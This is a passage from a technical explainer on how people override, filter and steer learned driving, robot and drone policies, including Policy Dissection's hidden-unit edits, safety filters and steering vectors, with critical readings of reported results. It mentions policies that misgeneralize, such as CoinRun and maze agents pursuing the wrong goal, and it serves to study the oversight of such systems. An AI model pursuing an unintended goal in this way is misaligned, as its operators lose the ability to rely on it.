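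### Choosing the closest acceptable action

The rule developed by Reddy and colleagues doesn't average the two commands. It rates every available action, rejects the bad ones and carries out the remaining action that is closest to the human's. The ratings come from a learned value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in situation s. An action is acceptable if

Q(s, a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α)(Q_best − Q_min)

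Q_best and Q_min are the highest and lowest values among the available actions, and α is the tolerance for imperfect human commands. The system always carries out the highest-valued action when α is 0 and always carries out the human's command when α is 1.

Reddy and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft with two side thrusters and a main engine. The player can thrust left, right or neither, with the main engine on or off, which gives six possible actions. Suppose their values, measured from the lowest, range from 0 to 10. With α at 0.6, any action with a value of at least 4 is acceptable. If the player chooses left with the engine off, which has a value of 3, the system might carry out left with the engine on, keeping the player's choice of direction but changing the engine setting.

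The assistant couldn't see the landing site, so it had to infer the destination from the player's commands. The researchers first paired it with simulated pilots. One simulated a skilled pilot with slow reactions by repeating its previous action 85% of the time. Alone, this pilot landed successfully in 15% of games and crashed in 75%. With the assistant, it succeeded in 28.7% and crashed in 18.6%. The assistant by itself succeeded in 2.6% and crashed in 15.6%, so it usually avoided crashing but rarely found the site.

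Twelve people then played 30 games with the assistant and 30 without, on a version with sturdier landing legs because the original was too hard for them. All 12 succeeded significantly more often with the assistant and crashed significantly less. A test of its effect across the group gave F(1, 11) = 165 for successes and 260 for crashes, both with p < 0.0001. The assisted players crashed more often than the assistant alone because the assistant was following their commands.

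Four people also flew a real drone, making 20 flights under each condition, and again did significantly better with help. The researchers set α to 1 while a person was pressing a key and to 0 otherwise, so this experiment tested full takeover, with control returning to the assistant whenever the person released the keys, rather than the value-based rule. It worked because people could point the camera at the right object and the assistant could then fly to the landing pad.

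### When the value function is wrong

The rule can be no better than the values it relies on, which are also learned in training. In Lunar Lander, the human's command is part of the assistant's observation, so a new kind of pilot is a distribution shift. One simulated pilot signalled the direction of the landing site but never used the main engine. It succeeded in 46% of games with an assistant trained alongside it and in none with an assistant trained alongside the slow-reacting pilot. The slow pilot's success rate varied much less, from 29% to 38%, depending on which pilot the assistant had trained with.

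A value function can also assign high value to the wrong outcome in a new situation, as the CoinRun critic did with reaching the end of the level. An acceptable-action rule based on that critic might have blocked an operator who tried to turn back for the coin.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this by treating unfamiliarity as a danger in itself. Its filter rejects an action if the predicted next state has a low safety value, or if the prediction is too uncertain, even when that value is high. But the filter may also reject an unusual manoeuvre that the situation requires, and the backup policy that takes over may be just as far outside its own training distribution.

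Later methods have moved from choosing among a few fixed actions to adjusting continuous commands. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, Schaff and Walter (2020) trained an assistant to change the human's command as little as possible while satisfying general constraints. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) builds on such learned corrections for precise robot work. Training the assistant in simulation requires a stand-in for the human. Stand-ins that imitate recorded commands tend to fail when the assistant's corrections lead to situations absent from the recordings. The 2026 method instead looks up what people did in the most similar recorded situations, which keeps the stand-in's commands close to real behaviour.

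The agreement-based blend of Zhou and colleagues doesn't use a value function, so unreliable out-of-distribution value estimates can't affect it. However, it also can't detect when the operator's command is dangerous.

### Early and late corrections

Lidard and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles in *Safety with Agency*, where a safety filter corrected a person driving a simulated racing car. Q(s, a) estimates how close the car will come to the track edge or another car if the driver takes action a and the car then drives as safely as it can. V(s) is that estimate for the safest available action.

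They compared two filters. A last-resort filter leaves the driver alone until V(s) reaches zero, the point at which a crash is about to become unavoidable, and then takes over completely. The other makes the smallest change to the driver's command that satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ γV(s)

This has nearly the same form as the rule used by Reddy and colleagues, with γ in place of 1 − α, but the values measure safety instead of expected reward. If γ were 0.9, a driver with a safety margin of 10 m could lose at most 1 m of it in one step, while a driver with a margin of 1 m could lose at most 10 cm. The filter therefore makes small corrections well before the edge and becomes stricter as the car approaches it.

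In the study, 83 people drove for ten minutes with one of the filters or with none. The early filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time and the last-resort filter during 19.7%, but the early filter's average correction was much smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305). Drivers with the early filter felt more in control and found the ride smoother. They had almost no failures, significantly fewer than drivers without a filter. The two filters didn't differ significantly in safety, so the evidence against late corrections is more about comfort and control than accidents.

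Both filters used the same learned values, so the comparison isolates the effect of when and how they intervened. It doesn't show how either would perform under a distribution shift, since the track, the driver's car and the ideal weather were the same as in training. The researchers also deliberately put the car into dangerous states during training, because ordinary practice would have produced too few of them for the values to be reliable near a crash.

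Correcting a policy also gets harder the longer a person waits. In the braking example, an operator who reacts at once needs a deceleration of 4.9 m/s² to stop within 50 m. Waiting half a second raises this to 6.3 m/s², and waiting a full second raises it to 8.9 m/s², which is more than the assumed road allows.

### Handing back control

An override that prevents one failure can cause another, because it can leave the machine in a state the policy might never have reached by itself. After an emergency lane change, for example, a car could be at an angle across two lanes or nearly stationary on a fast road. The policy may drive well from the middle of a lane at normal speed but have no useful response from either of these states.

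Experiments with robot arms show that a learned policy's success depends on where it takes control. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), a software agent moved an arm into position and then handed control to a learned policy. The policy succeeded in 83.7% of trials from new starting positions overall, but in 59.1% of trials from positions more than 60 mm from its training trajectories. Only 6.1% of the agent's first handovers were beyond that distance.

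One remedy is to train on the states that overrides produce. In *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026), a robot arm moves out of the way when a person comes near, which can push it into positions missing from the policy's training data even if the policy has made no mistake. The method trains a model on these positions and uses it to guide the policy back. Ju and colleagues similarly trained their abort and protective-fall policies from snapshots taken during the flip, concentrating on the flight and landing phases. *Beyond Reward Hacking* proposes moving its walking robot's arms in many ways during training and including their positions and speeds in the policy's observation.

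With a frozen policy that lacks such training, the operator has to return the machine to a familiar state before handing back control. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of their success to people moving the arm to a position from which the policy could finish the task. A driver might do the same by passing the broken-down vehicle, returning to the middle of the lane and matching the speed of traffic. Handing back control while stopped behind the vehicle would probably repeat the original failure.

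Switching control can also change the command abruptly. If the operator is holding the wheel at −0.5 and the policy's command is 0.3, an instant handback changes the wheel command by 0.8 in a single step. Reducing g gradually over a second would smooth the change by blending the two commands, but this is safe only if the intermediate commands are safe, so the operator should straighten the wheel before letting go.

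## Steering a driving or walking policy through its hidden units

During an override, the operator has to drive the machine and then hand it back in a state the policy can handle. Both tasks become easier if the policy stays in control and the operator instead changes the activation of a hidden unit in its network. Policy Dissection (Li et al., 2022) is a method for finding which unit to change. It requires a trained policy, a few recorded runs and access to the hidden units.

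The idea comes from neuroscience. Researchers applied small electric currents to different parts of a monkey's motor cortex, the brain region that controls movement, and mapped which spot produced which recognizable movement. Li and colleagues build a similar map for a neural network, with hidden units in place of spots on the cortex.

### Matching hidden units to movements

The procedure starts by running the trained policy for five episodes. At every step, the program records the activation of each hidden unit (512 in the standard driving network) and the physical quantities that describe the motion, such as speed, heading and distance to the side of the road. This produces a time series for each unit and each quantity.

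Li and colleagues match hidden units to physical quantities, such as speed, by comparing how quickly they fluctuate. Comparing them value by value could miss a match, because a unit may rise slightly before the speed does, or fall whenever the speed rises. The researchers assume that the unit whose rate of fluctuation is closest to that of a physical quantity is the one that controls it, and they call this unit the motor primitive for that quantity.

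The program measures rhythm with a short-time Fourier transform. It cuts each series into overlapping windows of 64 steps, moving forward 16 steps at a time, and calculates how strongly each frequency is present in each window. The result is a spectrogram:

S(d, ω) = | Σ xₜ W(t − d) e^(−jωt) |², summed over the time steps t

Here xₜ is the recorded value at step t, d is the centre of the window and ω is the frequency. W is a set of weights that fade to zero at the edges of the window, which reduces the false frequencies created by cutting the signal into windows. At ten steps a second, each window covers 6.4 seconds of driving.

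The mismatch between a unit and a quantity is the distance between their spectrograms:

discrepancy = ‖S_unit − S_quantity‖

The discrepancy is the square root of the summed squared differences over all windows and frequencies. For example, suppose that in one window the strengths in the slow, medium and fast frequency bands are 9, 1 and 0 for speed, 8, 2 and 0 for unit A, and 1, 2 and 7 for unit B. The discrepancy from speed is about 1.4 for A and 10.7 for B, so A matches speed better. For each quantity, the program averages each unit's discrepancy over the five episodes and picks the unit with the lowest average.

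The formula compares the two signals' absolute strengths without putting them on a common scale. If speed is measured in large numbers and the recordings aren't rescaled first, a unit with wide swings could score better than one whose rhythm matches the speed more closely.

A spectrogram also ignores timing within the window, so a unit that falls when the speed rises looks the same as one that rises with it. To tell them apart, the program compares the phases of the two signals, meaning how far each has got through its cycle. It does this at the quantity's strongest frequency. (In the conference version by Li and colleagues, the formula picks the frequency where the two spectrograms differ most, which would be a strange place to compare timing. A later revision changed it.) If p is the average phase difference, then

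ρ = 1 − |2p| / π

v = cρ

When the two signals rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1, and when they are half a cycle apart, p is π and ρ is −1. The sign of ρ indicates whether a positive activation should raise or lower the quantity. We write the value v into the unit, and c sets the size of v. Li and colleagues usually found c by trying different values and watching what the machine did.

This calculation can fail to show the direction of a unit's effect. Li and colleagues assume that activating a unit sets the rate at which a quantity changes, so a speed unit would set the car's acceleration. When speed rises and falls in a regular cycle, it lags a quarter of a cycle behind acceleration, so ρ is zero whether the unit speeds the car up or slows it down. The formula gives a clear sign only if the recorded series is a rate of change or the unit's activation moves in step with the quantity.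 In practice, anyone tuning c would soon notice a wrong sign.

A unit's activation may fluctuate with the car's speed only because the unit passes on the speed reading from the observation, even if it has little effect on the pedals. To test whether the unit influences speed, researchers can overwrite it and see whether the car slows down.

### From a key press to a lane change

The published code, metadriverse's *Policy Dissection*, lets a person steer the driving policy with four keys by overwriting some of its hidden units. A student project from the UCLA RL Course (2022) reproduces the values written to those units, which are all in the first of the network's two hidden layers.

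| Key | Command | Unit overwritten | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Brake | 249 | −20 |
| A | Change to the left lane | 1 | −8.5 |
| D | Change to the right lane | 1 | +7 |
| W | Follow the lane | none | – |

Suppose the car is approaching a broken-down vehicle and the operator presses S. At every step from then on, the program replaces the activation of unit 249 with −20, whatever the observation. The other 255 units in the layer still respond to the distance readings, the car's state and the route. Each unit in the second layer adds up the first-layer activations, multiplied by learned weights, so the overwritten unit adds a fixed positive or negative amount to each sum. This lowers the throttle value that the network outputs, and once that value is below zero, the car brakes.

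The wheel output still depends on the rest of the observation, so the car can brake without leaving its lane. Li and colleagues describe the slowing as gradual but don't report the rate of deceleration. In the earlier braking example, a car at 80 km/h had to decelerate by at least 4.9 m/s² to stop within 50 m, even if the operator reacted instantly. The S key may therefore work better for an operator who sees the obstacle early than for one who needs an emergency stop.

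The value −20 is far outside the unit's normal range, because the tanh function limits every activation in this network to between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues describe overwriting a unit's output, which means the number goes in after tanh. The table supports this reading, since applying tanh afterwards would turn both −8.5 and −20 into almost exactly −1, leaving no reason to choose between them. The second layer thus receives a signal 20 times stronger than any that unit 249 could have produced in training. Surprisingly, the rest of the network still drives sensibly.

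For a lane change, the matched quantity is the distance to one side of the road. One unit is enough for both directions because moving away from the left edge means moving towards the right one, and tanh is symmetric around zero. The unequal values of −8.5 and +7 suggest somebody tuned each direction by hand.

How far the car moves depends on how long the unit stays overwritten:

final position = starting position + ∫ f(v) dt

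Here f(v) is the rate of sideways movement that the value v produces. If a value of −8.5 made the car drift left at 1 m/s, the car would cross a 3.5 m wide lane in 3.5 seconds. The command ends when the operator presses another key or a preset time runs out. The unit then goes back to computing its own activation.

The operator presses one key to change lanes, and the policy makes the wheel movements. A manual lane change takes 14 or more commands. The operator still has to check that the next lane is free. Li and colleagues didn't separately test whether the policy avoids a car beside it while unit 1 is held at −8.5.

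### Five drivers on 20 unfamiliar maps

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained driving policies on 50 MetaDrive maps with about two other cars per map and no obstacles. They tested the policies on 20 new maps with about six cars each and with traffic cones and broken-down vehicles on the road. Five licensed drivers took part, and the researchers repeated the tests without a human five times.

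The two training algorithms were proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO learns from new batches of the policy's own driving and limits how much each update can change the policy. SAC also reuses older experience and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

The operators helped in two ways. In manual takeover, they controlled the wheel and pedals until they handed control back to the policy. In unit activation, they pressed keys that overwrote motor primitives. The table also includes people who drove the whole way without a policy.

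| | Trips that arrived | Collision cost per trip | Operator steps per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no human | 75% | 3.37 | – |
| PPO, manual takeover | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| PPO, unit activation | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| SAC, no human | 75% | 5.75 | – |
| SAC, manual takeover | 90% | 0.42 | 26.5 |
| SAC, unit activation | 95% | 0.80 | 2.9 |
| Human only | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

Both kinds of help made a large difference. With PPO, unit activation raised the share of successful trips from 75% to 95%, or from 15 to 19 maps out of 20, and nearly eliminated collisions. The policy's parameters were the same in every PPO condition, so the improvement came entirely from the operator's commands and the policy's response to them.

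A trip counts as a success if the car reaches its destination, however many things it hits on the way. Since collisions don't end the trip, the failures must have had some other cause, such as driving off the road. The cost is the number of steps in which the car is touching something, so a cost of 3.37 could come from three brief knocks or one scrape lasting a third of a second.

The UCLA students ran the PPO policy on three maps, with and without a person activating its hidden units. The car reached its destination every time, but its collision costs were 17, 8 and 1 without help and 0 on all three maps with it. The students describe the unaided car driving straight into traffic barrels and finding its way around an obstacle by bumping into it. Their project reused the published code and included only a handful of runs, so it confirms that the method works as described but is not an independent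 replication.

### Comparing manual takeover with unit activation

The human effort figures for manual takeover and unit activation aren't directly comparable, although unit activation appears to need about a twelfth as much effort. The manual takeover figure includes every step in which the operator controls the car, while the unit activation figure includes only the steps in which the operator presses a key to start a behaviour. Two seconds of braking therefore count as 20 steps under manual takeover, but as one step if the operator taps S to start the braking.

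Neither figure includes the time spent watching. A person driving alone needed about 406 steps per trip, or roughly 41 seconds at ten steps a second. An operator who presses two or three keys on such a trip still has to watch the road throughout to know when to press them. Intervening this way reduces the physical work, and perhaps the skill needed to control the car, much more than it reduces the attention required.

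Whether unit activation was safer than manual takeover depended on the policy. With PPO, unit activation had a lower collision cost than manual takeover, 0.05 against 0.32. With SAC, its collision cost was higher, 0.80 against 0.42, and also higher than that of people driving alone. The SAC manual takeover results varied widely between repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the difference between the two methods could be partly due to chance. Still, the PPO figure is the best case and shouldn't be taken to represent unit activation as a whole.

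People who shared control with a PPO policy by activating its hidden units reached their destination 95% of the time, the same success rate as people who drove unaided. Those sharing control had fewer collisions and did much less manual work.

The smaller differences in the table call for caution. The gap between 92% and 95% is less than one trip in 20. Operators steered with a keyboard, a crude control that probably handicapped manual takeover more than unit activation. Li and colleagues also don't report the order of the conditions, so the drivers may have already been familiar with the maps when they tried some conditions.

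The more important gap is that neither the paper nor its appendix reports a control comparison for the hidden units, such as overwriting randomly chosen units or the second-best match for speed. A key press that slows the car shows that the chosen unit affects speed, but not that frequency matching finds better units than a simpler search would. With values as large as −20, quite a few of the 512 units might slow the car.

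Another useful comparison would keep the same keys but connect them to hand-written manoeuvres, so that S applied the brakes directly and A ran a standard lane change. People would need just as few key presses. Without this comparison, there is no way to tell how much of the benefit comes from editing the network and how much from giving people simple commands instead of a wheel and pedals. For a car, the hand-written manoeuvres might work just as well.

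Li and colleagues tested different network designs. With unit activation, a PPO policy using another activation function arrived on 88% of trips with a cost of 0.35, and one with six hidden layers instead of two arrived on 90% with a cost of 0.48. Both needed nearly five operator steps per trip. Li and colleagues conclude that the method is insensitive to the design of the network. It worked on all three networks, but somewhat less well on these two than on the original, and there are no results for these two without human help.

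### Walking robots

The case for steering through hidden units is stronger for legged robots than for cars. A person can brake a car manually, but nobody can control the 12 joints of a four-legged robot from a keyboard quickly enough to keep it walking. The only practical way to intervene is to give a command and let the policy control the joints.

Li and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, to walk forward as fast as possible over bumpy ground. Its observation contained 84 numbers describing its orientation, joint angles and joint torques over the last three steps, but nothing about its surroundings. They then put the robot among randomly scattered trees and let people turn or stop it by activating the units matched to turning and speed. For comparison, they trained another policy, with a depth camera, directly among the trees.

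| | Distance travelled | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blind policy alone | 6.55 | 18 |
| Blind policy with an operator | 16.94 | 414 |
| Policy with a depth camera | 18.64 | 445 |

The blind robot went more than two and a half times as far with an operator as without one. It went about as far as the policy with a camera, whose distance varied so much (a standard deviation of 6.45) that the difference between them means little. The operator steered the robot around obstacles it couldn't see, while the policy kept it walking. This is a much larger change than helping a car with an unfamiliar obstacle, because the blind policy had no input that could have let it avoid a tree.

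Some participants found the robot harder to work with than the car. They knew how a car behaves but didn't always consider how the ground affected the robot's balance. A stop command that would be safe for a car could make the robot roll or flip over if it was pitching forward on a downhill slope. Li and colleagues therefore combined the stop command with a second motor primitive that counteracts pitching, and still recommended stopping with care. metadriverse's instructions also warn users not to run fast with this robot.

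More complicated movements require several units at once. The table lists some of the behaviours that Li and colleagues produced in simulation.

| Robot | Behaviour | Quantities whose units they activated |
|---|---|---|
| Cassie (two legs) | Crouch or stand on tiptoe | Body height |
| Cassie | Jump forward | Knee torque, forward speed |
| Cassie | Backflip | Body height, pitch, knee force |
| Ant (four legs) | Spin | Turning rate |
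| BipedalWalker (two legs) | Front flip | Upward speed, pitch |
| BipedalWalker | Stand up from a split | All motor torques |

The last behaviour is recovery from a common failure of the BipedalWalker policy, in which the walker slides into a split with both legs on the ground and gets stuck. Activating the units matched to the walker's motors got it back on its feet and walking again.

Cassie is the most striking example because its policy had trained with only one constant command, to move forward. An operator chose among the evoked behaviours to get the robot through a parkour course that required crouching, jumping and sidestepping. Li and colleagues present this as a demonstration and give no success rate, so it shows that the method can work but not how often the robot fell.

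The researchers describe these behaviours as skills discovered in the network. This seems reasonable for crouching and turning, since a robot that walks over uneven ground constantly has to adjust its height and direction. It is less clear for the backflip, because the operators had to activate at least three units together, and the researchers set the duration by hand to stop the robot from flipping repeatedly. The two knees may also push with different force and make the robot roll, which another unit then has to correct. This looks more like assembling a new movement from height, pitch and leg force than triggering a backflip that the policy had already learned.

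### How precisely a hidden unit can control a robot

Keys are enough for coarse commands, but an operator may want a robot to face a particular direction. Li and colleagues tested this kind of control with ANYmal-C, a simulated four-legged robot whose policy had learned to turn in response to a command in its input. They controlled its heading either by using the command input as intended or by setting that input to zero and overwriting the unit matched to turning.

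In both cases, a feedback controller compared the robot's heading with the target and adjusted the command according to the error. For the hidden unit, c in the formula v = cρ therefore changed continuously instead of staying fixed while someone pressed a key.

The two methods tracked the target about equally well, although the robot responded slightly more slowly to a new target when the controller used the hidden unit. This is good evidence that one unit can carry a finely graded command. But the policy had been trained to follow turning commands, so its network had to contain some way of passing them to the legs. The experiment doesn't show how precise the control would be for Cassie, which had only ever received the command to go forward.

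### Whether one unit controls one quantity

Policy Dissection assumes that each physical quantity has a single unit that drives it. To support this, Li and colleagues tracked two of these units, called motor primitives, while training a PPO driving policy. The rhythm of one unit came to match the car's speed, and the rhythm of the other came to match the car's distance from the side of the road. The success rate rose quickly while the discrepancy between the first unit and speed fell, and the car left the road less often as the discrepancy between the second unit and roadside distance fell.

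The assumption predicts this result, but the test was likely to produce it anyway. The researchers chose these two units because they matched best at the end of training, so the units would tend to have matched less well earlier. The researchers also rescaled each discrepancy to run from 0 to 1, which hides how large the improvement was. A stronger test would be to choose units early in training and check whether they predict how well the policy drives later.

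In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) studied small control networks. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the unit's activation through a series of yes-or-no questions about the machine's physical state. They treated each path through a tree as one behaviour and calculated how much information every unit carried about it.

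One of their scores compares the most informative unit for a behaviour with the second most informative. It would be 1 if a single unit carried all the information, and about 0 if two units carried equal amounts. For ordinary fully connected networks, the type used in Policy Dissection, it averaged 0.30 in simple control tasks such as a pendulum and 0.18 in locomotion. A second score measures how closely each unit is tied to a single behaviour, and the same networks scored 0.94 and 0.96 out of 1.

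Together, the scores suggest that units are fairly specialized but that several contribute to each behaviour. Overwriting a specialized unit, as Policy Dissection does, should therefore have few side effects, which fits the finding that a braking car stays in its lane. But the other units that contribute to the behaviour keep responding to the observation and may counteract the change. That could be one reason the driving policy needs values as extreme as −20.

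The UCLA project contains a small hint of the same thing. The students added two commands that each slow the car while changing lanes. Both set unit 20 to −20, whereas the original brake command uses unit 249. If the new commands work as described, at least two units can slow the car, but the students don't explain why they used unit 20 or report collision figures for these commands.

Li and colleagues tested Policy Dissection only in simulation, and only on policies that take a list of measurements as input and produce continuous actions. They used the policy with a depth camera for comparison and didn't dissect it. They give no theoretical guarantee of safety and warn that a conflict between the operator and the policy could be dangerous.

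### Automatic edits in flying robots

Later research has applied the approach to physical robots, mostly by replacing the operator's fixed commands with automatic ones. In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) edited the activations of a frozen policy that flies small four-rotor drones around obstacles. They call their method the first to do this in a learned robot policy, although Policy Dissection had done so in simulation three years earlier.

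Their program first checks whether the current activations resemble those recorded shortly before a collision. If they do, a second network predicts the activations a few steps closer to the collision. The program passes this prediction to the rest of the policy in place of the real activations. The policy then responds as if the obstacle were closer than it is, and the drone turns away sooner. A separate test showed that the edit has to preserve the activations describing the drone's motion. Otherwise the policy may attempt manoeuvres that the drone can't perform.

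Das and colleagues tested this with eight simulated drones in 2,600 room layouts, and the edits reduced total collisions by nearly 90%. The unedited policy had crashed at least once in every one of these layouts, and the simulator repeated each flight exactly unless something intervened, so almost any change to the drones' paths might have avoided some of the crashes. But the predicted activations worked better than the other edits the researchers tried, so chance alone doesn't explain the result. The method also worked on real drones.

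A follow-up tested whether a fixed edit is good enough. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, trained a small second policy to choose new edits at every step. It doesn't act on the hidden units directly. Another network first converts the activations into a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and the second policy changes the features most closely related to the desired behaviour:

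new value = m × old value + c

The second policy uses the drone's state and the task to set m between 0.5 and 10 and c between −0.1 and 0.1. One task was to follow a given speed and direction, and another was to fly in a square formation. The table shows the error in each task and the share of 1,000 test episodes that had no collision.

| | Velocity error (m/s) | No collision | Formation error | No collision |
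|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.322 | 99.0% | 0.280 | 99.5% |
| Fixed edit | 0.305 | 99.0% | 0.466 | 22.3% |
| Learned correction to the output | 0.269 | 87.7% | 0.247 | 94.6% |
| Learned edit | 0.085 | 98.7% | 0.086 | 98.5% |

The fixed edit barely helped with velocity and badly disrupted formation flying, where the right movement depends on the other drones' positions. It shifts the activations by a constant amount along one feature, like holding down a key in Policy Dissection, but no operator was there to stop it. Li and colleagues' operators decided when to start and stop each edit, and their timing may account for much of the success in driving.

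The third row is relevant to choosing between overriding a policy's output and editing its hidden units. Das and colleagues trained a correction to the output with the same reward and amount of practice as the learned edit. The output correction was less accurate in both tasks, and in the velocity task only 0.1% of the drones reached their goal safely, compared with 89.9% for the learned edit. Changing the activations seems to have preserved more of what the original policy could do. Both methods were automatic, however, so the comparison doesn't settle which is better for a human operator.

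Choosing the right features also mattered. When the second policy could change all 30 activations in the layer directly, the formation error rose to 0.797 and only 66.6% of episodes were free of collisions. This supports looking for the relevant parts of a network before editing it, but it doesn't test the frequency matching used in Policy Dissection.

The learned edit could even produce behaviour that the original policy had no reason to learn in training. In a third task, the researchers added surveillance cameras to the room and rewarded the second policy for keeping the drones out of view. Camera detections of drones fell by about two-thirds, while 96.5% of episodes remained free of collisions. The original policy had never received information about cameras. As with the blind quadruped, that information came from outside the frozen policy, which supplied the ability to move.

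This accuracy requires a separate reward and training run for each new behaviour. Policy Dissection was designed to avoid this, and lets an operator with a keyboard try a new combination of units within minutes. The trained system is small enough to run at 100 steps a second on a real Crazyflie, a miniature drone, and four of them flew in formation around obstacles without further training. Das and colleagues give no formal guarantee that the edited policy will remain stable or safe.

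## Redirecting a policy's goal or plan from inside

In Policy Dissection, a key press triggers a movement such as braking, and the operator must choose the movements that will get the machine where it should go. If an edit could change the policy's destination instead, the policy could work out the route itself. This would suit failures like the one in CoinRun, where the agent moved skilfully but ran past the coin. Such an edit is possible only if some part of the network tracks the destination and a person can find that part.

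### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for such a part in one of the maze networks trained by Langosco and colleagues. This network was trained with the cheese in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze, but in the tests the cheese could be anywhere.

This agent doesn't always head for the corner. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Three distances, including how far the cheese is from the decision square, were enough to predict whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps around the walls. The network seems to have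 learned both goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations in 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that forms a coarse map of the maze. The researchers moved the cheese and found 11 channels with high activations wherever the cheese was.

To test these channels, the researchers ran the network on a second maze and copied the 11 grids from that run into its run on the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, it changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's location, along with a little other information. Even a perfect set of channels wouldn't reach 100% when the cheese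 was in a different place, because the two locations often lie along the same branch of the maze.

The researchers then set a single activation in one of these channels to +5.5. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although it sometimes ignored the edit too. To measure how well this worked, they took the direct route to a target square and averaged the probabilities of its steps:

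path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In mazes 13 squares wide, with the cheese removed, the per-step probability of a correct move averaged 0.647 over all target squares. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. Small differences per step compound over a route. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk the whole route without a wrong move about 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. Its chance of reaching the target is higher than that, because it can still arrive after a wrong move.

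Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits worked worst where an operator would need them most, for targets far from the route to the top right corner.

### Steering vectors

The +5.5 edit works only if someone knows which activation stands for which square. A steering vector avoids this requirement. It is a list of numbers, one for each activation in some part of the network, and a program adds it while the network is running:

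new activations = old activations + α × v

Here v is the steering vector and α sets its strength and sign. The vector is often the difference between a network's activations on two runs. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and called the difference in activations the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

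A second vector, for the top right corner, had the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. The researchers could also subtract the first vector and add the second at the same time without either edit interfering with the other. The difference between two runs can therefore provide a useful direction, but researchers have to test both adding and subtracting it.

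### Editing policies that learned by imitation

Since 2025, most research on steering vectors in robots has used vision-language-action models, most of which learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Their developers take a network already trained on images and text and train it to reproduce movements from recorded robot demonstrations. These policies also fail under distribution shift, but an edit that works on one of them is only indirect evidence about a policy that learned from rewards.

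Most of these experiments use π0.5, a model made by the company Physical Intelligence. One part of it processes the camera images and the instruction. A second part, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of movements. Both parts process tokens, each of which represents something like a piece of a word, a patch of an image or one planned movement. Each token has its own list of activations in every layer. The simulated tests mostly use LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm.

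Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found hidden units whose effect on the network's output matched words such as "fast", "slow" and "up", and held groups of these units at a fixed value. In simulation, the robot's hand moved 27.7% further on average when "fast" units were held high than when "slow" units were. The person chooses the words and the strength beforehand, and the policy still performs the task. These edits change how the robot moves but not what it is trying to do. Because the comparison is between two edits, it doesn't show how much either one changed the robot's normal speed.

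Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, adjust the size of the edit at every step. They first fit a formula that estimates some property of the robot's behaviour from a layer's activations x, averaged over its tokens:

estimate = w · x + b

A person chooses an acceptable range for the estimate. The program does nothing while the estimate is inside that range. Otherwise it adds the smallest vector that brings the estimate back to the nearest limit:

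push = (limit − estimate) × w / |w|²

Suppose x is (1, 1), w is (3, 4) and b is 0, which gives an estimate of 7. If the upper limit is 5, the push is (−0.24, −0.32), which lowers the estimate to 5.

In one test, a real robot had to pick up a mug of coffee by the handle, because gripping the rim would put a finger in the coffee. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which the robot made the better choice in this task and two others.

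| | Mug by the handle | Banana, not metal fork, for a blender | Glass, not plastic, bowl for an oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited policy | 14% | 52% | 48% |
| Reworded instruction | 46% | 40% | 62% |
| Fixed edit (Häon and colleagues' method) | 38% | 64% | 94% |
| Adjusted edit | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The adjusted edit did best in all three tasks and added only about 1% to the computing time. Before the run, a person has to label example runs and set the range. The policy then controls all the movement. The formula guarantees the estimate but not the robot's behaviour, which is why the robot still grabbed the rim in 26% of runs.

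Buurmeijer and colleagues found that simply clipping the policy's output also worked well when the requirement concerned the movement itself, such as keeping the arm above or below a certain height. Internal edits have a clearer advantage for choices such as which object to take, because no single number in the output represents those choices.

### Information that doesn't control the action

Information that can be read from a network may not affect what the robot does. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of five vision-language-action models. The classifiers identified the kind of instruction a model had received, such as a correct or an empty one, with over 99% accuracy. Yet the instruction often had little influence on the model's behavior. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway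 in 29 of 30 runs.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap when the instruction was changed to name a different object. In simulation, four models went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. A classifier could still identify the new object from the activations with high accuracy. Robot datasets often pair each scene with a single task, so a policy can learn to choose the object from the scene alone, much as the CoinRun agent could score by running right. An operator who changes the instruction may therefore have very little effect on what the robot does.

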